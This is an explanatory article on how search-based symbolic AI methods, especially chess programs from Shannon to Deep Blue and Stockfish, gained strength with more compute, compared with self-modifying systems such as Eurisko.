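# Symbolic and search-based methods that improved with more computing power, compared with self-modifying programs

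## What it means for a method to improve with more compute

Symbolic artificial intelligence programs work on explicit symbols, such as board positions, logical formulas and if-then rules. Many of their methods are forms of search, which generate possible answers and test them until one passes. Computers have become millions of times faster since researchers wrote the first such programs in the 1950s, and some of the search methods have become far stronger over the same period. Chess programs played like novices in 1957 and beat the world champion in 1997. Programs that play Go, prove theorems or solve logical constraints also gained from faster machines. Separately, researchers tried to build programs that reason about their own methods and rewrite them. The best documented of these is Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, from the early 1980s, but neither it nor its relatives went on to improve in a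 similar way.

Compute is the amount of calculation available to a program, whether from faster hardware, more processors or longer runs. The returns to compute are how much a stated measure of performance rises when the same program gets more compute.

### Generic search and metalevel architecture

A generic search is a fixed procedure that generates candidates and tests them, and never alters its own rules. For example, to solve a sliding puzzle with fifteen numbered tiles and one gap in a square frame, a program can try every possible slide, then every sequence of two slides, then every sequence of three, and stop when the tiles are in order. A faster machine lets the program reach longer sequences in the same time, but doesn't change how it searches.

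A metalevel architecture has an explicit, hand-built layer that reasons about, chooses or rewrites the program's own methods. Davis and Buchanan, in *Meta-Level Knowledge*, called the contents of such a layer "knowledge about knowledge". Genesereth (1983), in *An Overview of Meta-Level Architecture*, distinguished base-level actions, which achieve the program's goals, from meta-level actions, which decide which base-level actions to perform. One of his examples is a simple consultation program that answers a user's question by chaining if-then rules. Other rules govern how those rules are used, for example by requiring the program to finish all its deductions before asking the user anything, or to try a more certain rule before a less certain one. On each pass through its loop, the program uses this upper layer to choose a step, carries it out and records it.

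Genesereth's consultation program chose only among methods that a person had given it. Eurisko wrote new heuristics (rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing success), so its upper layer could change what the program did next.

Genesereth held that advice from the meta-level could save a great deal of running time, possibly an exponential amount, but he also warned that reasoning at the meta-level can take at least as long as reasoning about the problem itself. If the advice saves no time, the meta-level reasoning only slows the program down. More compute could therefore help such a program a lot or hardly at all, depending on the quality of the advice.

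The history suggests that compute helps generic search but not hand-built metalevel architectures. Self-modifying programs may have fallen behind because they lacked compute, in which case an old program on a modern machine should keep producing better results the longer it runs. Or their design may have been wrong, in which case its results would level off early however long it ran. Another explanation emphasizes architecture less and evaluation more, meaning the test of how good a candidate is. A chess program can score a position in a tiny fraction of a second, but nobody has an equally quick test for whether a new heuristic is worth keeping.

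### Computation or knowledge

The best-known general argument for relying on computation is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning. It starts from the falling cost of computation. Over the few years of a research project, the available compute looks roughly constant, so researchers improve their programs by building in what people know about the domain. This works at first, but over a longer period the gains level off and the built-in knowledge can even hold progress back, while methods that use more computation keep improving. Sutton drew this pattern from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and named search and learning as two methods that seem to scale without limit.

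In the essay, Sutton argues from four selected cases in which computation won, and he gives no measurements of performance against compute. The essay is also less clear about self-modifying programs than its reputation suggests, and both a supporter and a critic of Eurisko could quote it. He wanted researchers to build in "only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity", which sounds rather like a program that discovers its own heuristics. But Eurisko started from heuristics that people wrote by hand, and Sutton advised against building in human knowledge.

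Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, and Feigenbaum had made the opposing case earlier, in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). Their Knowledge Principle holds that a program performs a complex task well primarily because of the specific knowledge it can bring to that task. Their main example was Dendral, a program that works out the structure of a molecule from laboratory data. In one typical problem, the molecule had the formula C20H43N, and the limits of three-dimensional space alone left 42,867,912 candidate structures. Rules about chemical valence cut that to 14,715,814. Heuristics for reading a mass spectrum reduced it to 1,284,792, and further chemical principles to 1,074,648. Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) data then left a single structure. Lenat and Feigenbaum remarked that one could match this result either by using 43 million processors or by talking to chemists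 and writing down what they know.

The example is strong, but it slightly overstates the value of knowledge. The valence rules cut the candidates by a factor of about three, and the mass-spectrum heuristics by about eleven. All the steps before the last cut them by a factor of about 40. The last step cut them by a factor of more than a million, but it used additional measurements of the molecule as well as the rules for reading them. The figures don't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the data.

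Lenat and Feigenbaum also argued more generally that the time needed for a task often grows exponentially with its size, so faster or parallel hardware removes only a constant factor, whereas knowledge "may chip at the exponent". They made an exception for tasks with a fixed target, such as beating all humans at chess, where a large enough speed-up could succeed without the Knowledge Principle. Deep Blue confirmed this about chess ten years later.

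They were equally firm that intelligent behaviour needed no sophisticated new control structure, since they saw control strategies as just more knowledge. They also reported that Eurisko was ultimately limited by its lack of everyday knowledge about the world, not by processor time as they had expected. This is first-hand testimony against the view that Eurisko merely lacked compute. Lenat was by then building Cyc, a project to enter such knowledge by hand, so the diagnosis also supported his next program.

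### The arithmetic of a search tree

A game program looks ahead through a tree in which each branch is a possible move. The branching factor b is the average number of choices at each step, and in chess a step is a ply, one move by one player. A tree of depth d has b^d leaves, the positions at its far end. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) uses a round figure of ten moves per ply, which gives 10,000 positions to evaluate at four plies and 1,000,000 at six, so two more plies take a hundred times the work.

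Now turn the formula round. A program that can afford N leaves reaches depth log N / log b. Multiply its compute by k and the depth becomes (log N + log k) / log b, so the gain is

log k / log b

levels, whatever the depth was before. Chess has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. Tenfold compute then adds 1 / 1.544, or about 0.65 of a ply. Chess programs do better than this because they can skip branches that cannot affect the choice of move, and an effective branching factor of 6 is a reasonable figure for them. At b = 6 the same tenfold increase adds 1 / 0.778, or about 1.3 plies.

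Reducing b also has the larger effect of multiplying the search depth, whereas more compute only adds to it. Cutting b from 35 to 6 roughly doubles the depth for the same compute. A program that can examine 1.5 million leaves searches four plies ahead at b = 35 and nearly eight at b = 6. Reaching that greater depth at b = 35 would take about 1.2 million times the compute. This is what chipping at the exponent means, and Lenat and Feigenbaum were right about the arithmetic. They were less right to treat reducing the exponent as something only domain knowledge could do, since a fixed procedure with no expert knowledge of chess can skip branches that cannot affect the result.

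### Elo ratings and the choice of measure

Depth is not the same as playing strength. For strength the usual measure is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. The difference D between two ratings predicts the stronger player's expected score, with a win counting as one point and a draw as half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Under the Elo formula, a player's expected score is 50% against an opponent with an equal rating, 64% with a lead of 100 points, and 76% with a lead of 200. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and each rating depends on the pool of opponents, so 2500 on a list of computers may not represent the same strength as 2500 on a list of people.

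Thompson and colleagues found that, over the history of computer chess, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of about 242 Elo points; for Go the figure was 246. If a program gains exactly 242 points from each tenfold increase, searches with an effective branching factor of 6, and starts 484 points behind a fixed opponent, the formulas above give the following results.

| Compute | Plies added | Rating against the opponent | Expected score |
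|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0 | −484 | 6% |
| 10× | 1.3 | −242 | 20% |
| 100× | 2.6 | 0 | 50% |
| 1,000× | 3.9 | +242 | 80% |
| 10,000× | 5.1 | +484 | 94% |

The Elo rating rises by the same amount at each step in the table. Match scores go from very low to very high over two steps in the middle, then appear to stall. The gain per extra unit of compute falls from about 27 Elo points in the first step to about 0.03 in the last. The table therefore supports both the claim that compute helps enormously and the claim that it has sharply diminishing returns, so a claim about returns needs to specify the scale used.

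The same trouble arises outside games, where a common measure is the number of test problems solved within a time limit. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) needed a test set for programs that decide whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once (the satisfiability problem, or SAT). They rejected a well-known collection from the early 1990s because a modern solver finished almost all of it in under a second per problem. A machine ten times faster would have shown almost no gain on that collection because the problems were too easy.

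### Three kinds of evidence

The cleanest experiment gives one program more compute and changes nothing else, so any improvement is the effect of compute on that program. The result holds only for the range tested, and the rate of improvement measured at one second per move may not hold at one hour. The choice of opponent also matters. A program that plays a slower copy of itself shares all of the copy's misjudgements, so the match may exaggerate how much the extra time helps against other opponents. This experiment also cannot show how much of the historical progress came from better programs.

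One can test how much a method's progress depends on more compute by running old and new programs on both old and new hardware. The essay *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes two matches. The first runs the old program on the hardware of its day and measures how little compute the new program needs to beat it. The second runs the new program on modern hardware and measures how much compute the old program needs to catch up. In the essay's invented example, the new program needs 1% as much compute in the first match, and the old program needs 10,000 times as much in the second. If real results differed that much, programmers would have been fitting their programs to bigger computers, and no single number would describe software progress. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke (2021) tried the part of this comparison that runs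 an old program on new hardware.

Fichte and colleagues tested SAT solvers from 1996 to 2019 on a computer from 1999 and on one from 2019. Each solver attempted 200 problems, with 900 seconds for each. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old machine and 76 on the new one, a gain of 3. A 2019 version of MapleSAT solved 77 on the old machine and 195 on the new one, a gain of 118. This is good evidence that the benefit of more compute depends on the particular program, not on the field as a whole. The new machine also had far more memory (128 gigabytes against 1.5), so speed was not the only difference, and the researchers cautioned that other solvers or test sets might give different results.

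Historical correlation is the weakest evidence that a method improves with compute, though it covers the longest period. Thompson and colleagues collected chess programs from 1957 to 2019, over which time compute per program grew about a hundred-million-fold, and found that differences in compute account for 88% of the variation in Elo. They argue that the relationship is causal, which would leave 12% for everything else, including better algorithms. But hardware and software improved together. If programmers find better methods at a steady pace while machines get faster at a steady pace, a regression on compute will attribute most of the gains from better methods to compute. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* gives a small example of hardware and software changing together. The best program's rating rose almost linearly, then jumped by about four years' worth of progress in 2008,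 when the rating contest introduced new hardware and the software also improved.

In the 2022 paper, Thompson and colleagues also cite a finding that fits poorly with their 12%. It holds that a modern chess program, running on a single 100-megahertz personal computer from 1994, would have played at Kasparov's level. Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to do that a few years later. Software must therefore have contributed much more than the regression leaves for it, and the figure of 242 points is best read as the pace at which machines and programs improved together.

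## Shannon's two chess strategies and why full-width search won

Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) set out the basic design that most chess programs have followed since. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about 10^120. A computer can't search them all to play perfectly, so the program has to stop before the end of the game and estimate who is ahead.

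Shannon proposed a scoring function that estimates a position's value by adding up White's advantages and subtracting Black's. A queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. Each doubled, backward or isolated pawn subtracts half a point, and each available legal move adds a tenth. The king counts 200, so losing it outweighs everything else. Shannon described the half-point and tenth-point weights as his own rough guesses.

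The program then needs a rule for turning scores into a choice of move. Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, with these scores from White's side:

| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | +5 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +2 | +6 | −7 |
| C | +4 | −6 | 0 | −6 |

Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so White should choose the move whose lowest score is highest, which is A at +1. Move B could lead to +6, the best score in the table, but only if Black blundered. This rule, called minimax, works at any depth. The program scores the leaves and works back to the present position, taking the minimum where Black moves and the maximum where White moves.

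### Type A and Type B

Shannon's Type A strategy, which later programmers called full-width search, applies minimax to every legal move down to a fixed depth. Shannon thought it would be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side, or six plies, meant scoring about a billion positions. Even at one microsecond per position, which he considered very optimistic, the program would need more than 16 minutes for each move. It would also stop at six plies even in the middle of an exchange of queens, when the score is meaningless.

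People play differently. Shannon cited an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, in which a chess master thought aloud while choosing a move. The master looked at 16 lines of play and 44 positions in all.

Type B, or selective search, was Shannon's attempt to get closer to this. It adds two functions to Type A. The first tests whether a position is quiet, for example by checking whether any piece is under attack by a less valuable one, and the program follows a line until it reaches a quiet position. The second rates how promising each move is before the program searches it. Checks, captures and attacks rate highly, and the required rating rises with depth, so the program considers nearly all its own first moves but only the more forceful continuations. Shannon warned that this screening must not throw out moves that merely look bad at first sight, since a move that leaves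 a piece open to capture is often very strong.

Shannon still favoured Type B, which was reasonable given his figures. He didn't want the computer to copy a human player. It was fast and accurate but poor at recognising patterns, so he expected it to rely more on calculation than people do. But with the possibilities multiplying by 1,000 at each full move, he thought a little selection would help a great deal.

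Shannon also considered a self-improving program, in which a higher-level program would adjust the weights in the scoring function based on the results of its games. He thought this was possible, but the methods so far didn't seem very practical to him. Programmers put their effort into the search instead.

### Alpha-beta pruning

Shannon's estimate of the computation required assumed that a Type A program has to score every leaf. Alpha-beta pruning avoids this by skipping branches that cannot affect the result, and it still chooses a move with the same value as full minimax would. Researchers knew the underlying idea by 1958, according to *From Minimax to Manhattan*, a history of game-tree search.

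In the table above, the program proceeds as follows.

1. It scores all three replies to A and finds that White can be sure of at least +1. It stores this number as alpha.
2. It scores the first reply to B and gets −7. Black can now hold White to −7 or worse, so B cannot beat A. The program skips the other two replies without scoring them.
3. It scores the first reply to C and gets +4. C might still be better than A, so the program continues. The second reply gives −6, which rules C out, and the program skips the third.

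The program has scored six leaves instead of nine and still chooses A. In deeper trees it also stores a second number, beta, for the score that Black can be sure of. It uses beta to skip White's remaining options in any position that Black would never allow.

The saving depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it had looked first at Black's strongest reply to C, it would have scored only five leaves. If it had taken the moves in the order B, C, A, it would have scored all nine, because A, the good move that rules out the others, would have come last.

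Knuth and Moore published the standard analysis in 1975. For a tree with b moves at every position and a depth of d plies, the smallest number of leaves that alpha-beta can score is

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding d/2 up and down. The Chessprogramming wiki, an online reference for chess programmers, credits the formula to Michael Levin in 1961. It has a simple explanation. To prove that White's best move is worth at least a certain score, the program needs one good move for White at each turn but must check all of Black's replies, which gives b^⌊d/2⌋ leaves. To prove that White can't do better, it must check all of White's moves but needs only one good reply to each, which gives b^⌈d/2⌉. The line in which both sides play their best moves appears in both counts, so the formula subtracts one. For the small table, b is 3 and d is 2, and the result is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5.

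In chess, with b = 35 and d = 6, plain minimax scores 35^6 = 1,838,265,625 leaves. Alpha-beta with perfect ordering scores 42,875 + 42,875 − 1 = 85,749, about 21,000 times fewer. At Shannon's one microsecond per position, the time falls from half an hour to less than a tenth of a second. Searching two plies deeper multiplies the best-case work by about 35 instead of 35², so the effective branching factor is the square root of 35, or about 5.9.

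A real program can't order its moves perfectly, because that would require knowing the best moves before the search. Sturtevant (2013), in lecture notes on game search, gives the number of leaves searched with average ordering as b^(3d/4). In the same example, that is about 8.9 million leaves, 200 times fewer than minimax but 100 times more than with perfect ordering, so the next step was to improve the ordering.

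### Iterative deepening, transposition tables and quiescence search

With iterative deepening, a program searches to one ply, then starts again and searches to two, then three, until its time runs out. If each search takes six times as long as the one before, all the earlier searches together add only about 20% to the time of the last one. Each search also provides a good order for trying moves in the next, because the best move at five plies is usually a good one to try first at six. The program also has a move ready whenever it has to stop.

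A transposition table stores positions the program has already searched, along with their scores and best moves. Players can often reach the same position by different routes, such as moving a knight and then a pawn, or the reverse. When a position comes up again, the program can reuse the result if the earlier search was deep enough. If it wasn't, the program can still use the stored best move to help decide which moves to search first. In chess, Othello and checkers, programs with these improvements search trees close to the smallest possible size.

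Quiescence search makes the scores more reliable. Suppose White's queen captures a defended pawn on the last ply. The score shows White a pawn ahead, although Black is about to take the queen. A program with quiescence search keeps looking at captures, and sometimes checks, until the position settles down, and only then scores it. Searching the extra positions takes time, but without them a single exchange at the end of a line could ruin the choice of move. Full-width programs adopted this, the first of Shannon's two Type B changes, but dropped the second, the screening of moves.

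### Why selective programs stopped improving

Early programs screened moves heavily because they had so little computing power. A routine called the plausible-move generator rated the legal moves by rules of thumb and kept only the best few for the search. This allowed a deeper search with fewer leaves. By the alpha-beta formula, six plies need 85,749 leaves with 35 moves per position, but ten plies need only 33,613 if the generator keeps seven moves per position.

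A selective program can fail when its move generator drops an important move. If that move is the only one that saves the game, the program won't play it however long it runs, because extra time goes into searching the moves that remain. Deeper in the tree, the program may overrate a plan because it has dropped the opponent's one good reply. A full-width program also makes mistakes, since it searches only to a limited depth, but with more time it can search deeper and correct some of them.

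A small error rate is enough to cause this. If the generator includes the necessary move 95% of the time, and its errors are independent across 40 moves, it gets through a game without an omission only 13% of the time (0.95^40). At 99%, the figure is 67%. These figures somewhat exaggerate the damage because in many positions the second-best move is almost as good, though strong opponents tend to create positions where it isn't.

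Richard Greenblatt's program, written at MIT in the 1960s, took the method far enough to become the first program to play in human tournaments. The programmer Richard Cichelli reported in an ACM newsletter, *Fourth United States Computer Chess Championship* (1973), that it searched fewer than 20,000 end positions per tree. It used its chess knowledge to order the moves and to discard most of them. Programs of this kind often found the obvious move quickly but had trouble when the right move was not obvious.

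Cichelli's report also describes TECH, James Gillogly's brute-force program at Carnegie Mellon, which searched as many as 500,000 end positions. It scored positions only by material and spent less than 5% of its time on chess knowledge. The reigning champion, however, was Chess 3.6, a selective program that searched fewer than 20,000 end positions. In the early 1970s, then, a search at least 25 times larger was not enough to win, although TECH's very simple scoring makes this an unfair test of full-width search.

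Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world chess champion, took selection much further in a Soviet project that ran through the 1970s and into the 1980s. He believed a computer could reach grandmaster level only by playing as a grandmaster does, looking at very few moves in great depth. His program, Pioneer, solved some difficult set positions but never became a tournament player.

David Wilkins's PARADISE, from the end of the 1970s, is the most carefully argued of the three. Wilkins accepted tree search for verifying ideas but objected to using it to discover them, because that produces very wide trees. PARADISE used hand-written rules to recognise patterns in sharp middle-game positions and turn them into plans. It then checked the plans by searching tens or hundreds of positions, which let it follow a promising line much deeper than full-width programs of the time could. But the search could only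 check moves that some rule had suggested. Wilkins also designed it to finish without an outside limit on depth or width, so a faster machine would mostly have reached the same answer sooner. To find more, PARADISE needed someone to write more rules.

### Slate and Atkin drop their move generator

David Slate and Larry Atkin at Northwestern University made the most influential change from selective to full-width search. Their selective program was already the best in the United States, so they had no competitive reason to start again. In the chapter *Chess 4.5* (Slate and Atkin, 1988; first published in 1977), they list national titles in 1970, 1971, 1972, 1973 and 1975, the first three of which they won with selective versions.

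In an explanation quoted at length in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)*, they said their generator seemed plausible enough and was much like those in other programs, but over the years they had built up "profound dissatisfactions" with it. While they were writing Chess 4.0, a suggestion from Peter Frey, a psychologist at Northwestern, set them thinking. They then "dumped selective searching in favor of full-width searching, ostensibly a more primitive algorithm". The generator had also used a lot of computing time, and dropping it saved roughly enough to look at every move.

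The new version won the 1973 championship, but in 1974 it came second in both the American tournament and the first world championship, where it lost to Chaos, a selective program. It regained the American title in 1975, and Chess 4.6 became world champion in 1977. The Computer History Museum's *Slate and Atkin at the 6th ACM North American Computer Chess Tournament* attributes their dominance of the decade to iterative deepening with hash tables (the usual form of transposition table) and to running on a supercomputer. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, credits Chess 4.5 as the first program to show that engineering for speed might work better than imitating human thought. Hsu designed the chips for Deep Blue, so he had reason to favor this view, but the results of the next few years support it.

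At the 1980 world championship, Chaos tied for first place with Belle, which had special hardware for full-width search. Belle won the play-off convincingly. *Computer Chess and Search*, a survey of the field, calls this perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than makes up for an apparent lack of knowledge. The result is suggestive, but one play-off is a very small sample, and Belle's hardware gave it an advantage in speed as well as method. Better evidence is that programmers who had invested in selective search gave it up. Cray Blitz, the 1983 world champion, also began as a selective program.

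### How selectivity came back

Pure Type A search didn't last long. By the mid-1980s, chess programs typically searched every move for the first few plies and became selective further down. In IEEE Spectrum's *How Computer Chess Changed Programming*, one of Deep Blue's builders credited brute force for Deep Blue's success against Kasparov but said the machine contained "a lot of selective elements". The Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon* describes most current programs as closer to Type A, with some features of Type B.

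Search extensions are one of three techniques that account for much of this. They search forcing lines a ply or more deeper, for example when a king is in check and has few legal replies. They are the safest way to search selectively because they deepen some lines without cutting any others.

In null-move pruning, the program passes its turn, so the opponent moves twice in a row. It then searches the resulting position to a reduced depth, perhaps three plies less than usual. If the program's position is still so good that the opponent would have avoided it, the program skips the full search, because making a move is nearly always better than passing.

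Late-move reductions depend on good move ordering. A program searching to 12 plies might search the first four moves on its list to full depth and the other 31 to only nine plies. With an effective branching factor of 6, a search three plies shorter takes about 1/216 as much computation. If one of those 31 moves scores better than the best found so far, the program searches it again to the full 12 plies.

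The old plausible-move generators lacked that second search. They judged a move by its appearance, and the program never reconsidered it. Late-move reduction also starts from a guess, since the move ordering may be wrong, but the program tests the guess with a search and reverses it if the result is surprising. This test improves with more compute. When the main search reaches 15 plies, the doubtful moves get 12, so the program would at first miss a quiet move whose point appears only after 11 plies, but would find it given more time. With a plausible-move generator, it might never find that move.

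In 1973, Cichelli wanted to replace fixed move generators with information the program gathers as it searches. His program would record which replies had refuted which moves and how well similar moves had done elsewhere in the tree, then use those records to decide what to search next. He noted that nothing in the method was specific to chess.

Null-move pruning can fail in some endgames because of zugzwang, a situation in which every legal move makes a player's position worse. Passing would be the best option if the rules allowed it, so the program overestimates its position when it tests a pass. Searching deeper doesn't always correct this error. Programmers usually turn the technique off when few pieces remain, or confirm its result with an ordinary search.

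They also check such rules from outside the program, by playing versions with and without a change against each other. The *Modern Chess AI Whitepaper* (2026), a teaching text, describes how programmers repeatedly solve a small problem, build the solution into a full engine and measure whether the engine has become stronger. A new pruning rule that looks reasonable may still weaken the engine, and enough test games will usually reveal this.

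## How much playing strength extra search bought in chess

Programmers can also use the test games that judge a new pruning rule to measure how much playing strength extra search adds. Two copies of one program play a match, and one copy searches a ply deeper or for longer.

### Matches between copies of one program

In 1982 Ken Thompson ran the first matches between copies of a chess program searching to different depths, using Belle, then the world computer chess champion. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reviews these and later matches. Thompson played 100 games at depths of three to eight plies, 20 for each pair of neighbouring depths. Each extra ply added 246 Elo points on average, and the gain showed no sign of shrinking at greater depths. A year later he and Joe Condon played 300 games in which every depth from four to nine plies met every other. The average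 gain was 217 points per ply, and it may have shrunk slightly from six plies onwards. If each extra ply takes six times as much computation, these gains equal about 95 and 84 points per doubling of compute.

Other programmers found similar gains. Phoenix gained 228 points per ply, The Turk about 200 and Hitech 195. Lotech, a version of Hitech with less chess knowledge, gained 232, so extra search may help more when a program has less knowledge. TechMate gained 156 points per doubling of its time, and Zugzwang gained 109 per doubling of its speed over nine successive doublings. These results surprised people because nearly everyone had expected the value of extra search to taper off.

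However, the matches were too short to show whether returns diminish. Suppose the deeper copy scores 15 points out of 20. The Elo formula gives it a lead of 191 rating points, but by Heinz's method the 95% range runs from about 40 to about 480. With a range that wide, the matches could easily fail to show the gain falling by half between four and eight plies. Heinz concluded that none of the earlier experiments had reliably measured the gain, and he estimated that a match needs at least 1,000 games to show whether returns diminish.

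Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) offered a different explanation in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*. Each extra ply was already bringing a smaller benefit than the one before in Othello and checkers. They argued that this was also true of chess, but that programs searching up to nine plies made so many errors that the decline didn't show. On this view, a deeper search kept winning because its shallower opponent made mistakes it could exploit. They also thought the great length of self-play games helped hide the decline, because it gives a small advantage more chances to affect the result. Heinz welcomed the attempt but doubted that the claim would pass a strict statistical test.

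Heinz's own experiment used Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time, at depths from 5 to 12 plies. The first report covered 17,150 games, including a calibration match between identical copies. White scored 51.4% in that match, so the openings were fair. Heinz later extended every match to 3,000 games, and *Self-play* (Haworth, 2002) gives the final results. The last column below shows the result of applying the Elo formula to the games that weren't drawn.

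| Depths in plies | Wins for deeper copy | Draws | Losses | Elo gain | Elo gain without draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 v 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 | 250 |
| 7 v 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 | 301 |
| 8 v 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 | 257 |
| 9 v 8 | 47.8% | 41.2% | 11.1% | 134 | 254 |
| 10 v 9 | 41.7% | 48.4% | 9.9% | 115 | 250 |
| 11 v 10 | 37.5% | 50.8% | 11.7% | 92 | 202 |
| 12 v 11 | 35.3% | 53.1% | 11.6% | 84 | 193 |

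The playing strength gained by searching one more ply halves between seven and 12 plies. Haworth recalculated the statistics and found stronger evidence for this decline than Heinz had claimed. The decline across six, eight, ten and 12 plies holds with more than 99.9% confidence, although the results at some neighbouring depths, such as eight and nine plies, are too close to tell apart.

Much of the decline comes from draws. The deeper copy loses about as often at 12 plies as at seven, but it wins fewer games and draws more, which pulls its score towards 50% and its rating gain towards zero. Without the draws, the gain stays at about 250 points until ten plies and then drops to about 200. Excluding draws can also mislead, since a program that searches deeper only to draw has gained nothing in a tournament. But the comparison suggests that part of the decline occurs because a good enough defence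 usually holds in chess, not because deeper search fails to find better moves.

Heinz tested only one program, Fritz, and warned that others might behave differently. He fixed the nominal search depth but left Fritz's extensions and pruning switched on, so a "12-ply" search went deeper in some lines and shallower in others. Because he fixed depth instead of time, his figures don't directly measure the gain per doubling of compute.

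Researchers can also measure the effect of deeper search without opponents, by counting how often an extra ply changes a program's choice of move. Robert Hyatt and Monty Newborn did this in 1997 with Hyatt's program Crafty on 347 positions. Between nine and 14 plies, each new ply still changed the move in about 15 to 17% of them, and Heinz found a similar rate of about 15% in his own program at up to 16 plies. These steady rates don't rule out diminishing returns, because a changed move isn't necessarily a better one. Guid and Bratko (2007) ran three programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games. They found that how quickly returns diminish depends on how good the position is for one side and on the quality of the program's evaluation, so no single figure gives the value of a ply in chess.

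### From ChipTest to Deep Blue

*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a series of machines, built by one group while these experiments went on, that tested the value of speed in games against people. ChipTest, built at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s, searched about 500,000 positions a second with a single-chip move generator. Its successor, Deep Thought, searched about 700,000, and in 1988 it became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. Part of the team then moved to IBM and built Deep Thought 2, which had up to 24 chess processors. It won two American computer championships and beat the Danish national team 3–1.

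Deep Blue I, which lost 4–2 to Kasparov in February 1996, had 216 chess chips and searched 50 to 100 million positions a second. The machine that beat him 3.5–2.5 in May 1997 had 480 chips. It averaged 126 million positions a second across all the match searches longer than a minute, and about 100 million in sharp positions. The often-quoted figure of 200 million was typical only of quiet positions. In three minutes the machine reached an average full-width depth of 12.2 plies, and it searched forcing lines more deeply. Its builders found that these extensions reduced full-width depth by about two plies, which they thought was worthwhile.

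Thompson and colleagues quote the Deep Blue team's estimate, made before the matches, that each tenfold increase in speed would add about 200 Elo points. Speed rose about 180-fold from Deep Thought to the 1997 machine, which would add 450 points on that estimate. Speed may well account for most of the improvement from beating one grandmaster to challenging the world champion.

Extra speed accounts less well for the difference between the two Kasparov matches. Deep Blue's speed rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5, worth 20 to 80 points by the same rule, but its score rose from 33% to 58%, which corresponds to a gain of about 180 points. Six games are too few to prove anything, and Kasparov may have played worse the second time.

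The builders' decisions are better evidence. After the 1996 defeat, Campbell and colleagues judged that Deep Blue already searched well enough, and they spent the great majority of their time on the evaluation function. They redesigned the chip to recognise more than 8,000 features of a position, up from about 6,400. Some of the new features addressed faults seen in the 1996 games, and others came from test games against Joel Benjamin. Benjamin, a grandmaster, had beaten a smaller version of the machine 2–0 and then become a consultant to the team.

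The team had made a similar choice with Deep Thought 2. Its hardware couldn't recognise bishops of opposite colours, which make a draw much more likely in the endgame, so they added a software patch for this and similar gaps. The patch slowed the whole machine and caused errors where the software and hardware searches met, but they kept it because the missing knowledge mattered more.

Deep Blue's hardware allowed a more detailed evaluation as well as a faster search. In an ordinary program, each feature added to the evaluation slows the search, so a more accurate evaluation can make the program play worse. Deep Blue's chips took a fixed time to evaluate a position, however many features the designers had included. But the designers couldn't add features once the chip was made, and good weights for 8,000 features were hard to find. The chips also had no transposition table, and the team left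 out null-move pruning because the early research had not convinced them. Deep Blue therefore spent much of its search time on positions that a later program would have skipped.

### New programs on slow machines

Slowing down a later program is the cleanest way to see how much such programs skip. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (hippke, 2021) does this with Stockfish 8, a free engine from 2016 that was among the strongest of its day. The experiment starts from the program's published rating of 3302, earned while searching about 17.5 million positions per move. Stockfish 8 then played a copy of itself that had half as much time, that copy played another with half the time of the first, and so on through 12 halvings. Subtracting the accumulated rating losses from 3302 gives a rating at each level. Each row of the table below covers four halvings, a 16-fold cut in compute.

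| Positions searched per move | Elo rating | Elo points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million to 1.1 million | 3302 to 3205 | 97 |
| 1.1 million to 68,000 | 3205 to 2802 | 403 |
| 68,000 to 4,300 | 2802 to 1903 | 899 |

The same 16-fold cut in compute loses nine times as many points at the bottom of the range as at the top. Each row would show a loss of 291 points if every tenfold change in compute made a difference of 242, as in the historical regression of Thompson and colleagues. Losses from a single halving ranged from 14 to 335 points.

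The results for individual steps are noisy. One step lowers the rating by 108 points, and the next three lower it by 67, 53 and 175. At the top of the range, hippke played only about 100 games per step, so the 14-point figure could easily be off by more than 14 points. The ratings also rest on a single anchor, and all the matches were self-play, which probably exaggerates the rating differences. But none of this would produce a ninefold difference between the top and bottom of the range, so the general pattern is secure.

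Kasparov's rating in 1997 was about 2860. Stockfish 8 reaches that level in hippke's results with somewhat under 100,000 positions per move. Deep Blue, at 126 million positions a second, would search about 23 billion in three minutes, more than 200,000 times as many. The comparison is rough, since Deep Blue and Stockfish count positions differently and Kasparov's and Stockfish's ratings come from different pools of opponents. But even if the ratio is 100 times too high, Deep Blue would still search more than 2,000 times as many positions, so better software had replaced a great deal of hardware.

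In 2020, hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a 1994 home computer, the finding that Thompson and colleagues cite. After repeating the experiment and measuring search speeds directly, instead of inferring them from general processor speeds, hippke corrected the date to 1997. Chess programs running on the home computers of their own time reached that level only in about 2006, so the gap is roughly ten years, down from about 15 in the first version.

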